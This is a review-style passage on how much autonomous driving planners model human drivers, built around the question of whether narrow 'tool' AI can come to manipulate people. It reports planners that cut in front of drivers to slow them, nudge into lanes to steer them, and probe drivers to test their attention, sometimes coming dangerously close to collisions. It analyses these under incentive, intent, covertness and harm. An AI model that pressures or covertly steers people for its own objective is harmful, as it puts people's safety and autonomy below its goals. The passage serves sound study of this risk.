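# How Much Narrow Autonomous Agents Learn About People: Self-Driving Cars and the Tool AI Argument

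## Background: driving software, human models and manipulation

A self-driving car is a narrow agent, a system that acts on its own within one kind of task. Its task is to get from one place to another without hitting anything, and much of that involves dealing with people. For example, the car may have to merge from an on-ramp in heavy traffic when its lane ends in a few seconds and the only gap in the next lane is slightly longer than the car. The driver of the van behind the gap may slow down, hold speed or close the gap, and the car cannot predict which from the vehicles' positions and speeds alone.

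Human drivers resolve such conflicts mostly by watching each other move. In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (2023), nine pairs of people drove through a simulated merge, each person controlling one car's accelerator and brake. They wore headphones so that they could not talk, and could respond only to the other car's movement. The researchers chose starting positions and speeds that would make the two cars collide if neither driver changed speed.

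Some people in AI safety propose keeping AI to bounded tasks under human direction ("tool AI"), partly because they think a narrow tool needs to know little about people and so has little it could use to manipulate them. The merge bears on this argument because driving is a narrow task that seems to require knowledge of people. How much of this knowledge do narrow agents have, where do they get it, and does it grow towards an ability to manipulate?

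### The parts of a driving system

Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe the classical design as a pipeline. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where moving objects will go over the next several seconds. The planner chooses a path for the car, and a control layer turns that path into steering, throttle and braking. In the merge, perception supplies the van's distance and speed, prediction supplies its likely path, and the planner decides whether to go.

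A human model is any part of a system, written by hand or learned, that predicts what a person will do, want or believe. It is fairly easy to find in this layout because most of it is in the prediction module. But if prediction finishes before planning begins, the forecast cannot depend on what the planner then decides. It may show the van keeping its speed and leaving too small a gap, when its driver would have braked if the car had started to move over. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, criticize the connections between modules more broadly, arguing that prediction may produce futures the planner cannot use, and that the planner may work from a summary that has lost information from the original sensor data.

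End-to-end learning is the main response. Engineers train the whole system together, using errors in the final driving to adjust every earlier part. Some early systems were a single network running from camera to steering wheel, but Guan and colleagues point out that many current ones keep internal structure and train it to improve the final plan. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov similarly says that "end-to-end" describes a training strategy, and that engineers can train a system with separate modules this way.

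Companies disagree about how much of the driving software to merge. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which one component predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path, and a separate layer then checks that path. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are going further, with networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands. A Waymo vice president told Axios that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar.

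The main consequence for the study of human models is that knowledge about people no longer has to sit in a labelled component. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a first training stage in which the network copies competent human driving and so picks up people's habits of merging and yielding. A car trained this way might merge politely even though no component ever outputs "this driver will give way". An outsider then has to infer the human model from the car's behaviour, which is harder than reading it off a diagram.

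### Five levels of human model

A driver's position and speed are visible to sensors. The driver's plans, habits and attention are not, yet these produce the next movement. Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2020), in *A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms for Modeling and Predicting Human Driver Behavior*, put this into a mathematical framework and sorted 200 published models by it. Driver $i$ at time $t$ has a physical state $x$ and an internal state $b$, receives an observation $z$ of the surroundings, and takes an action $u$:

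$$b_i^{(t+1)} \sim H_i(b_i^{(t)}, z_i^{(t)}), \qquad u_i^{(t)} \sim \pi_i(b_i^{(t)}), \qquad x_i^{(t+1)} \sim F_i(x_i^{(t)}, u_i^{(t)})$$

From left to right, a driver's observations update their internal state, the internal state produces an action, and the action moves the vehicle. The symbol $\sim$ means that each step is probabilistic. $F$ is mostly vehicle physics, which engineers can often model accurately. $H$ and $\pi$ are harder to model because they describe the person.

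Human models differ in how much of this chain they cover. The scale below runs from none of the person to a good deal.

| Level | What the model covers | What it would supply in the merge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Motion only | Where the van will be in three seconds if it carries on as it is |
| 1 | Immediate intention | The van's driver is probably about to yield |
| 2 | Internal state, such as attention, driving style or goals | The driver is looking at a phone, or tends to leave short gaps |
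| 3 | Response to the machine's own actions | If the car moves towards the lane line the driver will brake; if it waits, the gap will close |
| 4 | Beliefs about the machine, and how they change over repeated encounters | The driver expects robotaxis to back down, and has grown bolder with each one |

Levels 0 to 2 correspond closely to three tasks that Brown and colleagues distinguish: motion prediction, intention estimation and trait estimation. The scale itself is not standard in the field. Several of their examples of intention involve merging. Some models estimate which gap a car is aiming for, and others estimate whether a driver already in the lane will let it in. Brown and colleagues count both intentions and traits as internal state. The scale separates them because an intention to yield lasts a few seconds, while a cautious style may last a whole journey, so estimating the style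 means learning more about the person.

Level 3 differs in kind because the forecast now includes the machine itself. In *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, Sadigh gives the everyday example of a car that starts nudging into another lane, which makes the cars in that lane slow down. Sadigh writes that the driving industry commonly treats people as disturbances, like moving obstacles, and so leaves this effect out. Her planners include it by assuming that the car moves first and the person then responds (leader-follower planning).

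Testing a level 3 model also requires more than recorded traffic. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares driving through a recording to stepping into a video replay, where the other vehicles move but are "completely indifferent to your actions". A closed-loop test, in which the planner's choices change what happens next, can reveal wrong predictions of how people react.

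At level 4, the relevant part of the driver's internal state is what the driver believes about the machine. Brown and colleagues already include a driver's "mental model" of the surroundings in $b$, and the update function $H$ allows each encounter to revise it.

A system does not have to reach the levels in order. It could estimate fairly well how an average driver reacts to a nudge (level 3) without having any estimate of whether the driver of a particular van is average (level 2).

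### Theory of mind

Psychologists call the human version of this skill theory of mind. It involves predicting a person's behavior by treating them as someone who chooses actions based on their aims and beliefs. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) reviews the leading accounts of how people do this. On one account, theory-theory, children build something like a scientific theory of other minds and revise it with experience. On another, simulation theory, people use their own reasoning to work out what they would do in someone else's place, given that person's beliefs and desires.

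Cuzzolin contrasts both with pattern-based methods such as trajectory prediction, which can forecast what a person will do but cannot explain why. The practical argument for the richer kind of model is that it could handle rare situations. A driver who speeds up because he believes the merging car will stop at the end of the ramp may resemble nothing in the training data, but his behaviour makes sense to anyone who knows what he believes. But Cuzzolin also notes that if a theory of mind is itself learned from observation, it is unclear how it would make up for missing observations.

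Theory of mind spans several levels of the scale. Level 0 needs none, but models can include people's aims from level 2 and their beliefs about the machine from level 4. A level 3 model might contain only measured braking responses, or it might be closer to Sadigh's, which treats each driver as an agent that roughly maximises a reward based on factors such as distance to other cars. Sadigh's formula includes the driver's preferences but has no term for mistaken beliefs.

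### Prediction, influence and manipulation

Influence is any change in a person's behaviour that a machine's actions cause, whether or not the machine planned it. A forecast that the van will brake has no influence on the van's driver until the machine acts on it. A level 0 car that drifts towards the lane line through a steering error influences everyone who brakes in response. Influence is therefore too common to be worrying in itself. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) observes that almost any AI system in contact with people will influence them, and that some systems exist to do so. For example, a program that picks the order of a student's mathematics exercises would be useless if it had no effect on the student.

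Carroll and colleagues describe four elements that a definition of manipulation might draw on (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) and the problems with each, but they do not settle on one definition. Two cases help show how the elements work: the car that edges into the lane to open a gap, and a used-car salesman who tells a buyer that a crashed car has never been in an accident.

A system has an incentive for a behaviour when that behaviour raises its reward, or lowers its loss, in training. Carroll and colleagues suggest finding incentives by drawing the system's decisions, the relevant facts about the world and the reward as a graph of causes and effects. If a path runs from the decisions to the reward through a person's behaviour, the system has an incentive to control that behaviour. A car rewarded for progress has such a path, because when it edges over, the other driver brakes,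 the gap opens and the car gets ahead. The salesman's path runs through the buyer's belief to a commission. Designers can hide such a path from the system by having it plan with a model in which its actions do not affect people. A planner that treats other drivers as moving obstacles in effect uses such a model, even if nobody meant it as a precaution. Manipulation can also come from the data, since a system trained to imitate people can pick up manipulative habits from it.

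A system may fail to act on an incentive, for lack of data or capacity, so intent has to be considered separately. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if one can understand it as planning around the effect of its behaviour on some objective, a definition that makes no claim about machine minds. One test they review, modelled on criminal law, requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and stood to benefit. The salesman meets every condition, and so does a planner with a level 3 model that compares waiting with edging and picks edging because of the braking it forecasts. The level 0 car with the steering error fails the test because it foresaw nothing. The test is hard to run on learned systems, whose expectations about the world are often implicit, and researchers have not agreed on a better one.

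The two cases differ in covertness, the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues call an influence persuasion if people are aware of it and assent to it, and coercion if they are aware of it but do not assent. The edging car acts in plain view. A driver who sees it coming and willingly makes room has accepted a request. A driver who brakes unwillingly, only to avoid a collision, is closer to being coerced, since coercion leaves a person's reasoning intact but leaves them only one acceptable option. The buyer knows that a sale is under way but not that the history given for the car is false, and the sale depends on that ignorance. Carroll and colleagues treat such deception as a special case of manipulation. They leave open how much ignorance manipulation requires, which makes the edging car hard to classify, because the van's driver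 may see the manoeuvre without knowing that a computer is driving or that it has predicted the braking.

One test of harm that they cite is whether the person would have been better off on balance if the action had not happened. By that test the buyer of a damaged car was harmed, but strictly so was the driver who loses two seconds, and few people would call that a harm. Where to draw the line is a value judgement. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm is the undermining of someone's reasoning, which the salesman does even if the buyer walks away. Outcome harm occurs when the attempt works and leaves the person worse off. In their experiments with 10,101 participants, the frequency of a language model's manipulative cues did not consistently predict how successfully it changed people's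 beliefs or behaviour, so measuring one kind of harm is a poor substitute for measuring the other.

Philosophers disagree most about whether manipulation must be covert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, notes that people ordinarily call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulation, even though these are usually obvious to the target. Some accounts therefore define manipulation as pressure short of coercion, while others define it as trickery or as bypassing reason. Recent work on AI mostly treats manipulation as covert. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulative behaviour in language models, bases a similar definition on work by Carroll and colleagues, and neither definition requires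 harm.

A definition of manipulation suited to narrow agents has to allow for these disagreements. Here, manipulation means influence that the system is driven to produce, that works covertly or bypasses the person's judgement, and that may harm them. "Driven" means that training favours the influence and that the system produces it reliably, rather than once by accident. Influence that bypasses judgement can include open pressure that exploits a weakness.

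The salesman's lie meets this definition, but the car that edges over in plain view ordinarily does not. Small changes to the car would bring it closer to meeting it. Its planner might choose gaps in front of drivers it had classed as timid, or it might learn to swerve towards a lane it had no plan to enter, because startled drivers brake.

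## Planning moves that change what another driver does

A car that predicts where people will go and then keeps out of their way can get stuck. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the robot*, a paper on robots that move through crowds. In a complex enough scene, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours.

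Forecasts of where people will walk get vaguer the further ahead they reach, so the area each person might occupy grows until no free space remains for the robot. Trautman (2013) argued in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that better forecasts of each individual would not solve this problem. If several people walk shoulder to shoulder, even perfect forecasts of their paths leave no gap, and the robot has to go around them all. People make room for each other and would often make room for the robot, but a forecast that leaves out the robot cannot account for this. Across Trautman's 488 runs in a Caltech cafeteria at peak hours, a planner that ignored this cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best planner that modelled it. In one run, a robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

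Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, writes that cars that treat people as obstacles may never merge onto a highway, or may get stuck at four-way stops. Dragan was part of a group at the University of California, Berkeley, that built a planner to deal with this problem. The planner, described in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016), predicts how a driver would respond to each move the car might make and uses those predictions to choose the car's move.

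### How the planner works

Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, gives the full method. It starts with a joint description of the two vehicles, in which $R$ stands for the robot car and $H$ for the human driver:

$$x^{t+1} = f(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t)$$

The state $x$ holds both vehicles' positions, headings and speeds. Each $u$ is a pair of controls, steering and acceleration. In the equation, the next state depends on both vehicles' controls, so the car cannot work out the consequences of its own move without some estimate of what the other driver will do.

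The human model supplies that idea. The reward that it assumes the driver is maximising is a weighted sum of features of the situation:

$$r_H(x, u_R, u_H) = w \cdot \phi(x, u_R, u_H)$$

Sadigh wrote five features by hand. They cover distance from the edges of the road, distance from the middle of the lane, speed relative to the limit, heading along the road, and closeness to the other car. The weights $w$ represent how much the driver cares about each one.

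Nobody can read these weights off a driver directly, so the researchers inferred them from recorded driving, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of it. The inverse problem starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Let $R_H$ be the driver's total reward over a short stretch of driving. The method assumes that drivers usually do what is good for them but sometimes err, and that larger errors are rarer:

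$$P(u_H \mid x^0, w) = \frac{\exp\left(R_H(x^0, u_R, u_H)\right)}{\int \exp\left(R_H(x^0, u_R, \tilde{u}_H)\right) d\tilde{u}_H}$$

The denominator sums over everything the driver could have done. Under this formula, a manoeuvre worth one point more than another is about 2.7 times as likely. The researchers then chose the weights that made the recorded driving most probable. For example, if a driver keeps giving up speed to stay clear of other cars, a large weight on closeness fits the recordings better than a small one.

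The recordings came from one person driving in a simulator among automated cars that followed fixed routes. The planner's entire model of people therefore consisted of five hand-written features and weights fitted to that person's driving.

The next step is to predict the driver's response. In principle the two vehicles are playing a game in which each tries to influence the other. Sadigh gives several reasons for not solving that game. The computation is out of reach, the game may have several equilibria with no way to tell which one applies, and people do not seem to reason this way in everyday traffic. The planner uses leader-follower planning instead, which game theorists call a Stackelberg game. The driver takes the car's plan as fixed and picks the best response to it:

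$$u_H^*(x^0, u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x^0, u_R, u_H)$$

The car then looks for the plan that gives it the highest reward once the driver has responded:

$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\left(x^0, u_R, u_H^*(x^0, u_R)\right)$$

The second problem contains the first, because every plan the car considers requires a fresh prediction of the driver. To search efficiently, the planner computes how its reward would change if it altered its plan slightly:

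$$\frac{dR_R}{du_R} = \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_R} + \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_H}\,\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R}$$

The term $\partial R_R / \partial u_R$ is the direct effect, such as reaching the next lane sooner. The product that follows it is the indirect effect through the other driver, such as reaching that lane sooner because the driver braked. A planner that models people as moving obstacles sets $\partial u_H^* / \partial u_R$ to zero, so it leaves out any benefit from changing what they do.

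That derivative is the hardest part to compute, since $u_H^*$ is itself the result of an optimisation. Sadigh uses the fact that at the driver's best response, the slope of the driver's reward is zero. The slope must stay at zero when the car changes its plan, which determines how far the response has to shift:

$$\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H\,\partial u_R}$$

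The mixed derivative on the right measures how much the car's move changes what the driver would like to do. The bracketed term measures how sharply the driver's reward falls away from its peak. When it falls slowly, the driver loses little reward by adjusting and so adjusts more.

Finally, the car carries out only the first step of its plan, observes what the driver did, and plans again. This limits the damage from a wrong prediction, though it cannot undo a dangerous step the car has already taken.

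The model of the driver is crude. It assumes that the driver knows the car's plan over the whole planning horizon, which Sadigh justifies by keeping the horizon short enough for a person to guess what comes next. It also assumes that the driver never tries to influence the car in return. Sadigh says the model "would certainly not work well in adversarial scenarios".

### A merge with numbers

An invented example shows how the best plan changes when the calculation includes the other driver's response. The car and the van are at the on-ramp merge again, with the van slightly behind. The car can move over in front of the van or wait and merge behind it. The van's driver can hold speed or brake.

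Suppose the van's driver loses 1 point for each metre per second the van slows down, plus 10 points multiplied by the closeness of the two vehicles, which runs from 0 to 1. Braking slows the van by 2 metres per second. If the car moves over, closeness is 0.8 when the van holds its speed and 0.2 when it brakes. If the car waits, closeness is 0. The car loses 4 points for the delay if it waits, 1 point for a smooth merge, and 50 points for a near-collision.

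| Car's move | Van driver's response | Driver's reward | Car's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Hold speed | 0 | −4 |
| Wait | Brake | −2 | −4 |
| Move over | Hold speed | −8 | −50 |
| Move over | Brake | −4 | −1 |

A planner that treats the van as a moving obstacle predicts that the van will hold speed whatever the car does. The planner therefore compares −4 for waiting with −50 for moving over, and waits. The leader-follower planner works out the driver's best response to each move. If the car waits, the driver prefers to hold speed. If the car moves over, the driver prefers to brake, because braking gives the driver −4 and holding speed gives −8. The planner then compares −4 for waiting with −1 for moving over, and moves over.

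Under the exponential formula, this driver would brake about 98% of the time. The Berkeley planner considers only the most probable response, but averaging over both responses gives a value of about −1.9 for moving over, which still beats waiting. This result depends heavily on the weights. A driver looking at a phone might put a weight of only 3 on closeness. That driver would then lose 2.4 points by holding speed and 2.6 by braking, so the van would probably keep coming. A planner with the wrong weights would move over anyway. Sadigh later represented distracted drivers similarly, by lowering the weight on avoiding collisions, and had the car test whether a driver was distracted before committing to a maneuver.

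### What the cars did, and how drivers responded

The planner produced several manoeuvres that nobody had programmed. The car merged in front of a driver to slow them down. It straddled two lanes to get a driver to change lanes, and the driver moved into the third. At a four-way intersection, it backed up slightly, and the other driver went first.

As Dragan explains, backing up makes it safer for the other driver to go, and in the model this is enough to make going that driver's best response. The planner had no model of signals, but a real driver may well read the manoeuvre as a polite invitation, like a wave, in which case it works partly for a reason the planner does not represent.

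However, the researchers had coded the aims in these scenarios. In the slowing scenario, they gave the car a reward that rose as the human driver's speed fell. In the lane scenario, the reward depended on the driver's sideways position. The actions that produced these effects came from the optimisation. Sadigh and colleagues also report that a car whose only aim is to arrive sooner can benefit from merging in front of someone, but the user study in the dissertation mainly tested influence that the researchers had written into the reward.

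In that study, ten people drove in a simulator with a top-down view, using a steering wheel and pedals. All had held a licence for at least two years. The control version of the automated car had a reward for avoiding collisions and keeping up its speed. The experimental version added a term for the desired effect on the human driver, to test whether this would change what people did.

The car influenced human drivers in all three scenarios. Participants drove more slowly when the car was trying to slow them (p < 0.0001), further to the left when it was trying to move them left (p < 0.0001), and further to the right when it was trying to move them right (p < 0.001). At the intersection, significantly more of them crossed first (p < 0.0001). The effects on speed and position went in the intended direction but did not match the planner's predictions exactly, because real drivers did not behave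 quite like the model.

This is thin evidence about real roads. Sadigh lists the simple simulator, the short planning horizon and the restriction to a single human driver among the study's limits. A driver who met such a car every day might also stop giving way. The study is better evidence that a planner needs little information about people to change what they do, a narrower point that seems to me more important here. One person's weights on five features were enough to shift the behaviour of ten participants in whichever direction the researchers chose.

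The study does not show that the planner makes a car better at ordinary driving, because the car was rewarded for different things in the two conditions. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) addressed this in an extended version of the work, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, where they found that a car using the response model was more efficient than one that treated the person as a moving obstacle.

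### Whose reward counts

In the merge example, the car gains 3 points by moving over and the driver loses 4. The planner calculates the driver's loss but uses it only to predict that the driver will brake. The main objection to the method is that the planner models what the driver wants fairly explicitly, but uses that model only to predict what the driver will put up with.

*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018), which Dragan co-authored, makes the objection. It points out that a selfish objective did little harm while cars only kept out of people's way. Once planners took account of people's reactions, cars began to cut people off and inch into intersections to go first. Better models of people therefore make it more important to get the objective right.

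Their remedy is to add a courtesy term to the car's costs (a cost is a reward with the sign reversed):

$$C_R = C_R^{self} + \lambda_c \max\{0,\; C_H - C_H^{alt}\}$$

$C_H$ is the driver's cost given what the car does, and $C_H^{alt}$ is what that cost would have been in some alternative situation. The car's own cost rises if it makes the driver worse off than in the alternative, but doesn't fall if it makes the driver better off. Sun and colleagues base this on the finding that people weigh losses more heavily than gains. In the merge example, the undisturbed driver's cost is 0, so the car's cost is $1 + 4\lambda_c$ if it moves over and still 4 if it waits. The car moves over only if $\lambda_c$ is below 0.75.

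In simulation, raising $\lambda_c$ made the car leave a larger gap when it merged in front of a driver. When the driver was going faster, the courteous car merged behind instead. At a left turn, the courteous car waited in the intersection for the oncoming driver to pass, whereas the selfish car turned at once and forced the driver to brake.

It is harder to decide what to compare the driver's situation with. Sun and colleagues try three alternatives: the car is absent, the car does everything it can to help, or the car carries on as it was. These often lead to the same behaviour, but not always. Suppose a driver wants to turn right in front of an automated car that is coming straight through from the left. If the car had carried on, the driver would have had to slow down anyway, so by that standard the car causes no inconvenience and goes first. By the other two standards, it should yield.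 Choosing a standard means deciding what the driver was entitled to expect, which data about driving can't settle. The same difficulty affects any test of harm based on whether a person would have been better off without the machine's action.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether courtesy helps explain how people drive. They learned a cost function from 100 lane changes recorded on Interstate 80 in California and used it to reproduce another 53. Adding the courtesy term brought the simulated paths for those 53 significantly closer to the real ones. This is stronger evidence than a closer fit to the 100 used for learning, which an extra term would nearly always produce. So a driver model that leaves out concern for others is probably missing part of how people drive, and the purely self-interested driver model in the Berkeley planner predicts less accurately than it could.

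Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, take a different approach. Their planner maximises a weighted average of the two rewards:

$$R_J = \alpha R_R + (1 - \alpha) R_H$$

They call $\alpha$ the selfishness factor. When it is 1, the car plans only for its own goal, and when it is 0, only for the driver's. In the merge example, the car moves over only if $\alpha$ is above about 0.57, so a car that gave both goals equal weight would wait.

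Bansal and colleagues recruited 21 people for a task in which two cars start side by side and have to swap lanes before the road runs out. Participants drove with a keyboard and did not know that a computer was controlling the other car. Each completed 18 trials, with the computer's selfishness factor set to one of six values from 0 to 1, where 1 is fully selfish. Human drivers reached their lane significantly sooner when the factor was 0.6 than when it was 1. Surprisingly, the automated car did no worse at 0.6, failing to reach its lane in 2.1% of trials, compared with 6.7% at 1. Human drivers failed in 4.3% of trials at 0.6 and 8.3% at 1.

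The experiment is good evidence that balancing the two rewards can help both parties, but weaker evidence about how the Berkeley planner would have performed. Bansal and colleagues treat their fully selfish setting as equivalent to that planner for this task. But they attribute the selfish car's poor results to its false assumption that the human would work towards the car's goal. The Berkeley planner instead models a driver who pursues their own reward.

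The completely selfless car, with a factor of 0, missed its lane in 52.2% of trials, and participants rated it the least considerate. Its objective didn't favor any lane, so it wandered between them, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that people don't see a driver as considerate if it seems irrational. At the other settings, participants rated more selfish cars as less considerate. A later driving-simulator study, *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), similarly links drivers' positive experiences to automated cars that behave in socially familiar ways.

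Neither remedy reduces the information the car has about people. The courteous car still predicts the driver's response to every plan it considers, and it needs the driver's reward function to calculate how much it inconveniences them. In one of Sun and colleagues' simulations, a very courteous car backed up to block a third vehicle so that the human driver could pass undisturbed. The courtesy term did not cover the third vehicle. A car can use the same kind of human model to protect a driver or to push one aside, depending on its objective and which people that objective covers.

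### How close this comes to manipulation

The Berkeley planner reaches level 3 on the scale but only partly meets level 2. Its reward weights describe a driver's goals and style, but the basic version uses the same weights for every driver. The planner does not reach level 4, because the modelled driver has no beliefs about the car that could be wrong and learns nothing from one encounter to the next. Dragan presents the whole programme as giving robots a "theory of mind", and treats people's beliefs about the robot as a further step.

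Two of the four elements of manipulation, incentive and intent, are clearly present. The planner has an incentive because the formula for the change in the car's reward includes the effect of the driver's response. The incentive was more direct in the user study, where the reward included the driver's speed or position. The planner also has intent, because it selects a move to get the response it predicts.

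The planner's influence is mostly not covert. It cannot plan to deceive anyone, because it models the driver as already knowing the plan, but the purpose of a manoeuvre may still be hidden. Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues (2018), in *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People*, used the same kind of planner in a simulation to rearrange traffic so that automated cars could travel close together and the road could carry more vehicles. They write that optimising the car's reward "can implicitly *manipulate*" the human-driven car. A driver who changes lanes because the car ahead has slowed down could not know that it slowed down to cause the lane change. I think this is closer to pressure than to trickery, though, because the driver still chooses based on an accurate view of the road.

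How much harm these moves do depends on the car's objective. If the objective covers only the car's own safety and progress, the car will avoid collisions but will make other drivers brake, wait or take alarm whenever that saves it a little time. In the user study these effects were trivial. On a road, a car that relied on people to brake would need all of them to be paying attention. The basic planner can't tell drivers apart, so it can't detect who is paying attention or pick out timid drivers to cut in front of.

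## Estimating a driver's attention and temperament

Later work tried to tell drivers apart by estimating, for example, each one's attention or willingness to give way. This adds some of level 2 to a level 3 planner and raises the question of how much the car has then learned about the person.

### Nudging a driver to test their attention

In steady traffic, an attentive driver and a distracted one may drive identically, so a self-driving car may not be able to tell them apart just by watching. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) had the car do something that the two would react to differently. They call this active information gathering, or probing.

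The car starts with a short list of driver types. Each type $\theta$ is a copy of the earlier reward model with its own weights, and the car gives each one a probability $b_t(\theta)$. Roboticists call this set of probabilities a belief. When the driver does something, Bayes' rule updates the belief:

$$b_{t+1}(\theta) \propto b_t(\theta)\, P(u_H \mid x, u_R, \theta)$$

A type gains probability if it made the driver's action $u_H$ likely, given the situation $x$ and the car's own move $u_R$. This method is still in use. *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026) describes a planner that uses the same kind of update over a hidden driver parameter.

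The 2016 tests used two driver types, attentive and distracted. The distracted type was the general driver model with less weight on avoiding collisions. This model of distraction was the researchers' assumption and did not come from data on distracted people.

The merge example shows how an update works. Suppose, as before, that an attentive van driver puts a weight of 10 on closeness and a distracted one a weight of 3, and that the car starts by giving the two types equal probability. The car can now nudge towards the lane line as well as wait or move over. A nudge produces a closeness of 0.4 if the van holds its speed and 0.1 if it brakes. For the attentive driver, holding speed is worth −4 and braking −3, so the exponential formula gives a 73% chance of braking. For the distracted driver, the values are −1.2 and −2.3, so the chance of braking is 25%.

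If the van brakes, the probability that its driver is attentive becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.73}{0.5 \times 0.73 + 0.5 \times 0.25} \approx 0.75$$

If the van holds its speed, the probability falls to 0.26. If a second nudge also made the van brake, the probability would rise from 0.75 to about 0.90.

| Car's move | Attentive driver brakes | Distracted driver brakes | P(attentive) if van brakes | P(attentive) if van holds speed | Expected information |
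|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 12% | 12% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Nudge | 73% | 25% | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.17 bits |
| Move over | 98% | 45% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.30 bits |

The last column shows the expected fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit when two types of driver are equally likely and 0 when the car is certain. Waiting doesn't reduce entropy here, because both types behave the same way when the car leaves them alone. Moving over reduces it the most, but if the driver is distracted, the car finds this out by nearly hitting them.

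Sadigh and colleagues put this quantity directly into the car's reward:

$$r_R = \mathrm{Ent}(b_t) - \mathrm{Ent}(b_{t+1}) + \lambda\, r_{goal}$$

The first two terms reward the car for becoming more certain. The last represents its ordinary aims, above all avoiding collisions, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. To choose a move, the planner predicts each type's best response, calculates how the belief would change, and averages over the types. Ideally a car would judge the value of learning by everything it might later do with the knowledge, but that calculation requires too much computation, and the researchers do not claim to have solved it.

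### What the probes revealed

The planner came up with three probes: nudging into the driver's lane on a highway, braking slightly in front of them on a highway, and inching forward at an intersection. In simulation, where the human drivers followed the model exactly, probing gave a more accurate belief about the driver's state in every scenario than passive observation, which sometimes led to the opposite conclusion.

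Eight people aged 21 to 26 then drove in a simulator, paying attention in some runs and playing a game on a phone in others. The car gave "attentive" an average probability of 0.66 when they were attentive and 0.34 when they were distracted. Those averages combine probing and passive runs. When the two were compared, probing put significantly more probability on the correct state for both attentive and distracted drivers (p < 0.0001). This is decent evidence that a car can use a nudge to tell whether a driver is looking at the road. That distinction is fairly easy, though, and the study included no one who was merely tired or lost in thought.

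The car also acted on what it learned. It returned to its own lane when the driver was distracted, and at the intersection it stopped or even backed up. But Sadigh reports in her dissertation that the car's ordinary reward was not enough to ensure safety during the experiments, and that the car sometimes came dangerously close to the other vehicle or even collided with it.

Probing can also help the driver. In another of Sadigh's simulations, the car tried to learn whether a driver alongside wanted to merge into its lane. It slowed and shifted away to make room, because a driver who wanted to merge would then begin merging. The driver merged sooner than when the car only watched, although the car was not rewarded for helping. In the 2018 journal version, Sadigh and colleagues report that probing improved efficiency as well as the estimates.

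### Selfishness as an angle

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, studied something that sounds more like character than a passing condition such as attention. They borrowed social value orientation (SVO) from psychology, where it describes how a person divides rewards between themselves and someone else. Psychologists measure it through choices in simple allocation games, and typically find that about half of people are prosocial and about 40% individualistic.

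Schwarting and colleagues write it as an angle $\varphi$ that mixes the driver's own reward $r_1$ with the other driver's reward $r_2$:

$$g_1 = \cos(\varphi)\, r_1 + \sin(\varphi)\, r_2$$

A driver at 0° cares only about their own reward, and a driver at 90° cares only about the other driver's. A driver at 45° weighs both equally. A driver at −45° counts the other driver's loss as a gain, which the researchers call competitive. Suppose opening a gap lowers the van driver's reward by 2 points and raises the merging driver's by 3. The van driver opens it if $3\sin\varphi > 2\cos\varphi$, which holds for angles between about 34° and 90°.

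To estimate the angle, the system predicts how the driver would move at each of many candidate angles, then gives the most weight to the angles whose predictions are closest to the driver's actual path. The underlying rewards come from recorded driving, as in the Berkeley work, but the game is different. Schwarting and colleagues argue that in much of traffic it is unclear who leads and who follows, so they look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans in which each is the best response to the other.

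They tested the predictions on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101. The errors below are mean squared errors in position, relative to a baseline that treats other vehicles as obstacles that stay in their lanes.

| Prediction model | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Other vehicles as obstacles | 1.000 |
| Game between purely selfish drivers | 0.947 |
| Game with the best constant angle for each merge | 0.821 |
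| Game with an angle re-estimated throughout the merge | 0.753 |

Part of the headline 25% reduction in error comes from modelling the interaction at all. Compared with modelling the drivers as selfish players in a game, using the estimated angle cuts error by about 20%, which is a substantial gain from one number per driver. The rewards came from the same collection of recordings as the test data, so the test provides little evidence of how well the model would work on other roads. It was also not a closed-loop test.

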